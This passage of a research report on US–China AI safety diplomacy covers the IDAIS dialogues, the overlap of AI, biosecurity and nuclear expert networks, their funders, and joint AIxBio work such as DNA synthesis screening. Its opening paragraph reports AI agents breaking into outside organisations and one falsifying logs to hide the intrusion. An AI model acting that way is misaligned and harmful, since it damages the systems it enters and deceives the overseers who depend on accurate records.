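The main rival explanation is that summer's series of AI accidents, which might well have made a finance minister who had never heard of IDAIS want a way to tell Beijing that an attack was an accident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Karadeglija (2026), in *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*, lists later disclosures that Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations during testing, a Meta model had hacked another company, and Google's Gemini had hacked three more. VOA adds that Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for a breach of a government health data portal.

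The accidents cannot explain everything, because the two presidents had already taken up the idea of a dialogue in May. They also don't explain Bessent's worry about cyberattacks by non-state groups, since the agents belonged to large companies that were testing them. The London statement had warned about such groups in April, but it described abilities that security agencies could see for themselves. According to the statement, the best systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. An official who worried about this in May or September did not need to have learned it from Bengio or Yao.

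Summit politics probably explains the form of the agreement. A new dialogue let both leaders announce something alongside their trade talks without giving anything up. Sun Chenghao of CISS, writing in the same collection as Xiao, thought that Trump's wish to be seen as a peace president created an opening for cooperation on AI. The text names no agency and sets no threshold, which is what one would expect from officials who needed a result by a fixed date.

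Bessent presented the notification system as an American proposal, which also counts against IDAIS as its source. The IDAIS organisers describe their meetings with Chinese officials in the most detail, and they do not mention any serving American official at the first four dialogues. Crediting the scientists with the proposal would require showing how it got from them to the Treasury. The Brookings talks are a more likely route, since former American officials often move between research centres and government, but nobody has published evidence that the idea reached the Treasury that way.

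The case for influence is stronger inside China. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an account of the Venice meeting, Ya-Qin Zhang claimed that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a reference when writing policies and regulations. Zhang, a founder of the dialogues, gave no examples. But the two risks that Framework 3.0 names appear in the Beijing red lines of 2024, and deception was the main subject in Shanghai, where staff of a government institute signed the statement. The scientists were at least closely connected to people who write Chinese policy.

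This resemblance is not enough to show that the dialogues changed what Chinese officials believed. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements compiled by an American group that fears superintelligence, quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, on the danger of AI becoming a "runaway wild horse". He told the Security Council in July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, that people must be able to press a stop button. Scientists may have influenced him in other ways, since Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who later signed the first IDAIS statement, briefed the Council at the same session. The drafters of Framework 3.0 could also have read about deception in published research, including papers by American companies.

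On this evidence, the incident channel would probably have come about without the scientists, though perhaps in a vaguer form. Their influence on Chinese policy is more plausible, and the case for it would be much stronger if there were an early draft of the Framework with comments from Yao, Xue or the CAICT staff. IDAIS's clear achievements are smaller. Chinese and Western scientists have signed the same specific demands five times while their governments were restricting trade in the technology, and Chinese officials have heard those demands in person.

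### Sceptics in Washington and Beijing

American sceptics doubt that talks can achieve much more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US–China relations allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to slow down. McGuire still accepts that talks could help both governments understand the risks.

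Trust has also worsened. On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent met He, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of stealing the output of American models to train their own. China called the charge groundless. American officials who believe the accusation have good reason to worry about sharing safety tests, because a developer can use a test for a dangerous ability to learn how to produce that ability. Sheehan concedes this point and suggests sharing methods that improve safety a lot and capability very little, and moving to more general discussion if even that seems too risky. He also thinks the Americans should walk away if China offers safety measures only in exchange for advanced chips.

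Chinese sceptics see the safety talks as part of an effort to keep their country behind. The United States limits sales of advanced chips to China. In his September essay calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that a slowdown on Amodei's terms would preserve the American lead. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says Beijing regards Washington's "zero sum" thinking as the main obstacle to cooperation. Xiao warns that discussing safety will become impossible if Americans treat every Chinese advance as a threat.

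Sun replies to both groups that an incident channel requires each side only to recognise its own vulnerability, not to trust the other, and that named contacts with agreed procedures could prevent a miscalculation in the first hours of a crisis. This is a good argument for having a channel, but the two countries have a poor record of using them. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Leaders who suspect an attack may prefer to stay silent until they know more, even though a call would be most useful during that time.

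The US and Chinese approaches to governance are also diverging. Tanner and colleagues report that China wants to build its own international institutions for AI, so the two governments may discuss safety in rival organisations. Yann LeCun thinks the summer's incidents were mostly engineering failures, which would make better security at the companies more urgent than diplomacy.

Better security and better diplomacy may both depend on a missing rule, a legal requirement that American AI companies report incidents promptly. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, points out that the plan has no role for private companies, although they build the systems and are likely to learn of an incident first. The accord that six American companies signed with the White House in September is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement. Without a legal requirement, an AI agent could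 do serious damage in China before anyone in Washington knew to warn Beijing.

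## How many people, institutes and funders do the AI, biosecurity and nuclear communities share?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by scientists and public figures. The signatories wanted the world to take the risk of AI wiping out humanity as seriously as "pandemics and nuclear war". *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2026), quoted the statement three years later. The statement shows that people worried about AI compare it with the other two dangers. It doesn't show that they know the people who work on those dangers, since a computer scientist could sign it without knowing anything about pathogens or warheads.

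Carry-over between fields requires closer ties than a comparison between them does. An AI researcher and a biologist might write a paper together, work at the same institute or receive grants from the same foundation, and occasionally one person belongs to both fields. Some of these ties are more useful than others. Someone who belongs to both fields can introduce colleagues and vouch for them, while staff at two institutes with the same funder may never speak to each other.

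### Two ways to measure overlap

The overlap coefficient is the number of people on both of two lists, divided by the length of the shorter list. The Jaccard index divides the same number by the number of distinct people across both lists. Suppose a biosecurity panel has 25 members, an AI group has 100, and five people belong to both. The overlap coefficient is 5/25, or 0.20. The two groups have 120 distinct people between them, so the Jaccard index is 5/120, or about 0.04.

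A fifth of the panel belongs to the AI group, which is probably enough for news to travel between them. But of the people in either group, only one in 24 belongs to both, too few to call them a single community. Even if all 25 panel members belonged to the AI group, the Jaccard index would be only 0.25, because the AI group is much larger.

Researchers can apply the same measures to publications. Roytburg and Miller, who studied the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, counted joint papers instead of citations because people cite work for many reasons, while co-authors have worked together. Joint papers miss other ties, such as those between scientists who have met at private dialogues for ten years but never published together.

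### What researchers on catastrophe read and write

For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched an open catalogue for publications that use the terms "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437. They grouped the publications by how many references they had in common, giving more weight to rarely cited references. After they removed irrelevant material, ten clusters remained, including AI, climate change, pandemics, and food supply after a disaster.

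There was no cluster for nuclear war, while about a quarter of each year's publications were about AI. In contrast, Jehn and colleagues cite a study of the United Nations' digital library in which 69% of the mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war. They attribute the missing cluster to the fact that research on nuclear war began in 1945, long before anyone used these terms, and has remained a separate subject. Because nuclear specialists didn't need the new vocabulary, the missing cluster is weak evidence about whether they know AI researchers, but it suggests that the three communities share less vocabulary than the 2023 statement implies.

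All ten clusters shared at least a few references. The AI cluster drew heavily on the field's founding texts, because early authors such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom were particularly interested in AI. Shared references show that researchers have read the same texts, but Jehn and colleagues say it is unclear how much the research communities overlap.

A few individuals work on several dangers. David Denkenberger, one of the two most prolific authors in the review, mainly studies how to feed people after a catastrophe that blocks sunlight, such as a nuclear winter. He also co-wrote a classification of the ways AI could cause a global catastrophe.

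The Covid-19 pandemic may have led many more people to switch subjects. In 2020 the number of new publications on pandemics rose, while the number in every other cluster fell or stayed the same. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers put their other subjects aside to work on pandemics. If so, people in this field can switch from one risk to another within months. But newcomers could also have written the pandemic papers, and finding out would require counting publications author by author.

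The review has some limitations. Much technical work on AI safety appears on web forums, which the catalogue does not cover. Several of the reviewers also work at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters or at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, two of the four institutes where they find that many of the most prolific authors work.

### American and Chinese co-authors

Ties between American and Chinese researchers matter most for cooperation between rival states, and in AI these ties are strong. The National's *Chart of the week* (2025) reports that researchers in the two countries co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in a decade, more than any other pair of countries. Most of these papers were not about safety.

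*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for safety research. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and it kept that position in every later year with complete data. But a large majority of the American work had no foreign co-author. None of the study's 22 authors gives a Chinese affiliation, and four are on the IDAIS website's list of participants.

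China ranks lower as a partner of the United States in research on bias in AI, which belongs more to AI ethics. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 29 joint papers between the United States and Britain, 17 with Canada, 14 with Germany and 13 with China. American authors contributed to 389 papers and Chinese authors to 60, so their joint papers make up a much larger share of China's papers than of America's. The overlap coefficient for American and Chinese papers is 13/60, or about 0.22, and the Jaccard index is 13/436, or 0.03. For the United States and Britain, the figures are 0.37 and 0.07.

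Chinese researchers also publish a good deal on AI safety by themselves. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page, 21% of English-language articles on the subject from 2019 to 2024 had an American author, 12% had a Chinese author and 4% a British one. Among the most cited articles, the shares were 30%, 16% and 6%. Chinese output grew by 365% over the period and American output by 66%.

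These shares are rough. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, gives the American share as 30%, and a real fall of nine points in one year is hard to believe. The Observatory relies on a model that sometimes misclassifies articles, and many articles don't list the authors' countries. It also leaves out work published only in Chinese. Its definition of AI safety is deliberately very broad, so many of these authors may never have thought about extreme AI risk. The figures show that the two countries have plenty of researchers who could discuss AI safety with each other, but they show very little about whether any of them know a biosecurity or nuclear expert.

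### Comparing lists of names

Public lists of signatories show the overlap more directly. On 5 July 2026 the IDAIS website listed 47 people, most of whom had signed at least one of its first three statements. On 30 July, the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, had 43 signatories. NTI developed the statement with an international forum on AI and biology.

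Only three names appear on both the IDAIS and biosecurity lists: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi. By this rough count, the overlap coefficient is 0.07 and the Jaccard index is 0.03. Brian Tse of Concordia AI signed both the IDAIS statement in Shanghai and the biosecurity statement, but he is not on the IDAIS list. Adding him would raise the figures to 0.09 and 0.05.

All four are AI specialists who put their names to a warning about biology, but nobody on the IDAIS list is known mainly as a biologist. The biosecurity list includes other AI people, such as Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. It also includes George Church and David Relman, two of the biologists behind the 2024 warning about mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). On this evidence, AI researchers have taken up biosecurity more than biologists have taken up AI safety in general. This would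 make sense if AI researchers see biological attacks as one of several ways AI could cause a disaster, while biologists care about AI mainly when it affects biology.

Counting organisations instead of people makes the overlap look larger. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, is on the IDAIS list, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, is on the biosecurity list. Both belong to The Elders, a group of retired leaders, so they presumably know each other well. Anthropic has an employee on each list, as does the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but many people who work at a university that size will never meet.

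Nuclear experts are harder to find. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) drew on discussions among more than 100 experts in California in April 2026. They came from universities, national laboratories, governments and AI companies, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. Only the five-person secretariat formally adopted the principles, and none of its members is on either list above.

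The same is true of four nuclear policy experts who attended an assembly on AI and nuclear war in Italy that July. APLN (2026), an Asia-Pacific network that works on nuclear weapons, names them as Manpreet Sethi, Melissa Parke, Tong Zhao and Tatsujiro Suzuki. More than 200 people took part, according to CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026). Meetings like these may well create ties between the fields. Nine people are far too few to measure the overlap, but they give no sign that the nuclear experts at these meetings already belonged to the AI or biosecurity communities.

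### Is the overlap mainly Anglo-American?

Authors in the United States and Britain produced around 60% of the publications that Jehn and colleagues reviewed, and nearly all the rest came from other rich countries. The main conferences are in the same two countries, which makes it hard for researchers elsewhere to take part.

The people on both lists include Bengio, who works in Montreal, and Yao, Zeng and Tse, who work in China. Yao's university, Tsinghua, and Zeng's employer, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, are the two Chinese institutions that publish the most on AI safety. The biosecurity statement also has signatories from institutions in Nigeria, India, Singapore and South Korea.

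Organisers of international statements try to recruit well-known people from several countries, but only a few senior Chinese scientists may be both willing and free to sign. If so, the same names will keep appearing on statements about different subjects. The overlap is still useful, because a Chinese official who wants to ask about AI and biology can turn to someone who knows foreign experts on both. But a channel that depends on three or four people could close if one retired and another lost favour in Beijing.

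Some links between institutions don't depend on these scientists. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) runs a biosecurity dialogue with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, so two organisations whose names suggest a focus on nuclear weapons are discussing pathogens and AI.

### Institutes that work on several dangers

NTI has broadened its scope the most. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, and Sam Nunn, a former US senator, set it up in 2001 to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons, and it also took on biological threats. Two of its biosecurity staff, Jaime Yassif and Hayley Severance, signed the statement on AI and biology. NTI gave these biologists an affiliation that arms control officials recognised. This is a form of carry-over, but it doesn't mean that NTI's nuclear staff became experts on pathogens.

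The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. The centre has covered several dangers from the start, and its researchers study AI, biological risks, climate change and nuclear war. Tallinn also helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark, who signed the first IDAIS statement. That institute campaigns mainly on AI but has also worked on nuclear weapons.

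Stanford took another route by placing the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative within its Center for International Security and Cooperation, which has long studied arms control. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2022), written for a conference run by the initiative, discusses AI, pandemics and nuclear war together. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who signed the IDAIS statement in Venice, used to direct the larger institute that houses the centre.

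An institute can help specialists meet, but they may still work side by side without learning much from each other, so a list of its research programmes is not enough to show real exchange. Better evidence would be a nuclear inspector and an AI engineer at the same institute designing a way to check compliance with an AI treaty, particularly if officials then used it.

### Who pays for the work?

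Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has funded work on AI, biosecurity and nuclear risks. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

| Recipient | Subject | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Biosecurity | $16 million, 2017 |
| Rutgers University | Effects of nuclear war on the climate | About $3 million, 2017 |
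| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Policy on AI and other technologies | $55 million, 2019 |
| Center for AI Safety | AI safety | About $5 million, 2022 |

The Future of Life Institute has funded research on nuclear war with money from people better known for their interest in AI. Elon Musk gave it $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, donated cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. The institute has since given about $4 million to scientists studying the effects of nuclear war, including the nuclear winter that Crutzen and Turco's group had described in the 1980s.

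Critics worry that groups with the same funder can be mistaken for independent voices. The Johns Hopkins centre, NTI and the Center for AI Safety all have signatories on the statement about AI and biology, and all three have taken money from Open Philanthropy. A minister who heard from each of them that AI could help terrorists make a virus might reasonably think that three separate groups had reached the same conclusion. Open Philanthropy has also funded Georgetown's centre, whose Emerging Technology Observatory provides some of the data on who studies AI safety.

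Publicity can create a similar impression without any grant. Gardels wrote in *Noema*, a magazine published by the Berggruen Institute, that IDAIS was comparable to the Pugwash conferences. The institute had co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice, and its president had signed the statement. The comparison may be fair, but a reader unaware of the connection would give it too much weight.

Defenders reply that donors usually look for people who already share their concerns, so a grant need not have changed anyone's mind. Church and Relman had established scientific reputations long before anyone funded research on AI and biology. Grant recipients also disagree in public. Luke Kemp, who works at CSER, co-wrote a well-known attack on existential risk research, criticising its definitions, philosophy and faith in technical solutions. Much of this work would probably not exist without a few rich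 donors.

These are good reasons to think the experts are sincere, but sincerity does not make them independent of one another. If a donor supports ten groups because they agree with him, a minister learns little more from all ten than from one. She would learn more from a group that reached the same view with different funding, or from one that published a finding its donor disliked. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* recommends openness, which would also help because the source of funding matters less once a sceptic can repeat the test.

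The Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, says it takes no money from companies that develop AI. This removes one conflict of interest, but a group that refuses corporate money can still depend on the same foundations as other groups.

A shared funder could also help cooperation spread from one danger to another. Its staff know who works on each, and can introduce a biologist who has negotiated with Chinese officials to an AI researcher who is about to do the same. They can also pay for a first meeting that no government would support. The grants don't show how often this happens. To show that two experts met through a funder and later worked together, a researcher would need emails or travel records.

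Money may also draw nuclear experts towards AI without such a tie. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear weapons, announced that it would end its nuclear programme. Nuclear institutes then had to look for other donors while AI was attracting large gifts. Some had good reasons to study AI anyway, since armed forces were beginning to use it, but an institute that needs to replace a lost grant also has an incentive to describe its old work as AI research.

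## What have AI and biosecurity experts done together across borders?

Few people belong to both the AI safety and biosecurity communities, but since 2024 their institutes have jointly set up working groups, drafted recommendations and held dialogues. Several of these efforts included Chinese members. The biosecurity experts were already working with Chinese colleagues before most governments worried about AI.

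### Why the two fields work together

Chatbots built on large language models can explain scientific papers and suggest why an experiment failed. Biological design tools, trained on biological data, can propose new proteins and other molecules. Both are useful for making medicines but could also help someone who wanted to cause harm. Experts often call work on this problem "AIxBio".

NTI's *Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*, published in 2025, describes two dangers. AI may enable more people to cause harm with biology, and it may make it possible to create pathogens worse than any found in nature. Chatbots contribute mainly to the first danger, and biological design tools mainly to the second. The signatories thought the second could become feasible within a few years if nobody built safeguards, though they were unsure about the timing.

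Neither field can judge these dangers alone. AI researchers can measure how well a model answers questions about viruses, but they may not know which laboratory step most beginners fail at. A microbiologist knows that step, but not how quickly models will improve or whether developers can stop them from answering such questions.

### Does AI help beginners in the laboratory?

By early 2025 AI models were very good at answering biologists' questions. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was less clear whether a beginner with such a model could do the physical lab work.

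Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to test whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 participants the internet and the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and gave the other 76 only the internet. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy.

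Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the three central tasks, against 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the results of all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI moderately lowering the success rate, more than doubling it, or anything in between.

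The main result is weaker evidence against a large effect than it looks, because so few people finished. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the observed success rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even if they did not finish.

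Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in manual skills that are easier to learn by watching. The models also often gave incorrect advice, according to a later study of the participants' chat transcripts by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Developers can probably correct bad advice in a later model more easily than they can teach a beginner to handle cells.

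AI companies had already taken a more cautious view. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with GPT-5 that August, and both companies kept them for the main models that followed. The trial's participants used Opus 4 throughout and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The trial's modest results are compatible with the companies' warnings, since being unable to rule out serious help is different from showing that a model provides it. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for the best models.

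AI and biosecurity experts therefore largely agree on the direction of the effect, but have little evidence about its size. The trial brought the two fields together, since one of its senior authors works at METR, and the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, both helped pay for it. But the organisations behind it were American, and no comparable trial has had both Chinese and American sponsors.

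### The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines

The main US–China precedent concerned biology rather than AI. Scholars at Tianjin University's Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy wrote a model code of conduct for biologists, which China and Pakistan submitted to a review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention in 2016. From January 2021 the scholars revised it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies. InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* describes close contact with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry during the drafting, and Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2021) says that both supported the work.

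Scientists from more than 20 countries took part in the discussions, which led to ten principles for scientists and their institutions, completed in July 2021. The principles were meant to prevent misuse of biological research without obstructing useful work.

China then promoted the guidelines in official forums. On 23 September 2021, its ambassador to the United Nations sent them to the Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2021). The South China Morning Post reported that a senior Chinese diplomat also presented them at a symposium on the convention in Geneva, while China and the United States were arguing about the origins of Covid-19. The InterAcademy Partnership urged the convention's members to endorse them. The members could do so only by consensus, and their review conference in late 2022 did not endorse them.

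The guidelines did better in less formal settings. The World Health Organization cited them in its 2022 guidance on responsible research. In the Global Health Security Agenda's *Statement on Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), a working group of countries that cooperate on infectious disease supported them as part of its response to AI.

China had proposed a code of conduct five years before the joint drafting began, so the guidelines are poor evidence that American experts changed Chinese policy. The experts did turn China's proposal into a text that the US government could support while official relations were bad. The text was also easy to support, because the code is voluntary and gives nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. The American biologists who met Soviet colleagues in the 1980s had lacked that right too.

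The relationship between the two centres outlasted the diplomatic campaign. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins centre, and Weiwen Zhang of the Tianjin centre both signed a 2024 warning about mirror life and the 2025 statement on AI and biology.

### What scientists promised and warned about

In March 2024 more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins published a set of voluntary commitments. David Baker of the University of Washington, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, helped lead the effort. The signatories promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. A university or funder could check this from receipts. But the scientists who volunteer for such a promise are probably those least likely to misuse a protein. The signatories were also regulating their own field, since protein designers are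 both the biologists and the AI developers.

A December 2024 paper in *Science* warned that immune systems might not recognise mirror life, meaning bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. Its 38 authors worked in the United States, Britain, China, India, Japan, Brazil and several other countries. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her attempt to make a mirror cell, a sacrifice that few experts in any of these fields have made in response to a warning.

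The mirror-life warning had little to do with AI, but it soon reached a US–China dialogue that covered both subjects. In November 2025, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) held a Track II meeting on biosecurity in Beijing with experts from universities, companies and non-governmental organisations. Their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*, issued in February 2026, said that mirror organisms should never be created and that countries should develop rules against them. This agreement came quickly, fourteen months after scientists published the warning, but no company or army was known to want mirror bacteria, so agreeing to forbid them meant giving up very little.

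In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar in California to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference there, where biologists agreed on safety rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The anniversary meeting discussed AI alongside biological weapons and synthetic cells, and its participants published separate appeals instead of one set of rules. AI researchers had already borrowed the model of the 1975 conference in 2017, when the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar that produced 23 principles for AI.

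The 1975 Asilomar conference is hard to copy because the scientists there ran the laboratories that did the risky experiments. They had already paused some of those experiments, and the American government soon wrote rules similar to the conference's recommendations for research it funded. Most researchers who meet at Asilomar to discuss AI do not control the companies that build it.

### The standing groups

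NTI first convened its forum on AI and biology in 2024. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists more than 25 members of the forum, including Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, Weiwen Zhang, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Other members work in Nigeria, India, Jordan and Singapore. According to NTI, more than 50 experts took part in two of the forum's early working-group sessions, on design tools and on assessing risks.

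In August 2026 NTI and Concordia AI set up another group for people in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States who test what AI models can do in biology. Two testers can get different scores from the same model if one allows it more reasoning, and testers do not always report how much they allowed. The group plans to write a common template for reporting results. It will also ask members to apply the same finding to a decision about releasing a model, to see whether they disagree about the evidence or about how much risk to accept.

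NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) limits members to discussing public information in general terms. The group will not test any particular model, and NTI does not publish the list of members. These rules probably make it possible for Chinese and American testers to meet, and they prevent the meetings from spreading dangerous knowledge. But members cannot use the group to find out what a company or government is hiding. The group's best prospect is to develop the shared standards of validity that AI safety researchers lack.

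Science academies tried a more official arrangement in February 2024, when experts from all five UN regional groups met in Trieste, Italy, to simulate a scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention. The experts chose AI as their subject. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) calls this a proof of concept. The convention has never had a permanent body of this kind, so governments have no official place to ask scientific questions about subjects like AI.

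### Screening DNA orders

AI and biosecurity experts agree most closely on DNA synthesis screening. Scientists routinely order custom DNA from companies. A company that screens its orders checks each sequence against known pathogens and toxins, and verifies that the customer is legitimate. AI can design a dangerous sequence, but somebody still has to make the DNA, so screening can stop some attacks however good the AI becomes.

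Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which grew out of NTI's work and opened in Geneva in 2024, develops free screening software and common standards so that smaller suppliers can do the same. Its head, Piers Millett, belongs to the AIxBio Global Forum.

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biosecurity experts in an open letter asking the United States to require screening, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. AI companies could support this easily, because DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost.

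On 5 November the US government issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), based on coverage in *Science*, reports that the policy will take effect in stages over 340 days. The June letter may have helped, but it was not the origin of the policy, since the Trump administration had promised new rules in 2025, when it scrapped its predecessor's.

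Biosecurity experts approved of the policy, with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called it real progress, but doubted that the agency in charge would have enough money to carry it out. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that it does not cover researchers without federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it applies only in the United States.

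Gronvall's objection matters most for cooperation between states. By ChinaTalk's count, China has about a third of the world's DNA suppliers, so a customer turned away by an American company might try a Chinese one. RAND (2026) recommends nine safeguards against AI-assisted biological attacks, including screening, and likewise found that several of them lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

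Screening could still spread without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep their American customers. That would be a result of trade rather than ties between experts, and Chinese suppliers that sell only at home would not have this incentive. NTI and CACDA asked for compulsory screening in both countries, under each country's own laws, which would cover these suppliers if the Chinese government agreed.

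### How AI dialogues took up biology

The IDAIS statements from Beijing and London covered biological misuse, although hardly any of their signatories specialise in biology. The signatories appear to have taken the concern from published work and from biosecurity colleagues in their own countries, not from meetings with Chinese and American biologists.

Biosecurity experts had a larger part in a less well-known dialogue on military AI. INHR, a non-profit with an office in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research centre, run it for retired generals, diplomats and technical experts from China, the United States and other countries. The dialogue set up a working group on AI and biology in May 2024. During 2025 the group consulted experts in Geneva and Shanghai, including alongside meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention.

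The group's work led to twenty recommendations. Fifteen organisations endorsed them, including the Tianjin and Johns Hopkins centres, IBBIS and Concordia AI. INHR and CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* cites the Tianjin guidelines as a precedent for codes of conduct in AI and biology. It also recommends that each government name an official contact for these risks, whom a worried scientist or foreign ministry could call.

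The Brookings–Tsinghua talks have covered biology too. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in them for seven years, discussed shared concerns about AI-assisted biological attacks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Nicole Wheeler, a biosecurity expert who works on DNA screening and belongs to the AIxBio Global Forum, helped write the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report in 2025.

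### Has this led to carry-over or agreements?

Trust and access explain most of the cooperation. The clearest case is the INHR and CNAS working group, whose organisers had brought Chinese and American experts together on military AI and used that dialogue to start one on biology. Similarly, NTI and CACDA, two arms control organisations, added biosecurity and then AI to their discussions.

The case that the military dialogue made this cooperation on AI possible is weaker. The Tianjin and Johns Hopkins centres had worked together since 2021 and could have discussed AI without help from retired generals. The dialogue probably did more to bring other people into their discussions than to create a link between the countries. It would deserve more credit if emails or minutes showed that Chinese officials took part because they already trusted its organisers.

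Copying institutional designs has been less productive. The Asilomar meetings and codes of conduct gave AI experts a familiar way to state principles but no control over the people who would have to follow them. A few individuals, such as Tse and Wheeler, connect the two fields, though they have mostly worked through groups that others set up.

None of this has produced an agreement between states on AI and biology. The American screening policy is a national rule. The closest the United States and China have come is a general promise to jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account of their September summit quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In May, Scott Bessent had said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And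 China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). Neither government had published such a protocol by the time the leaders prepared to meet again in mid-November.

Officials seem to share the experts' concern. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* listed biological weapons among the risks that worried both countries before the November meeting. A joint rule on DNA orders would be a reasonable first request, because it would not slow either country's AI companies and the experts have already agreed on its outline. The Chinese government would still have to decide whether to impose the rule on its suppliers.

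## What have AI and nuclear experts done together across borders?

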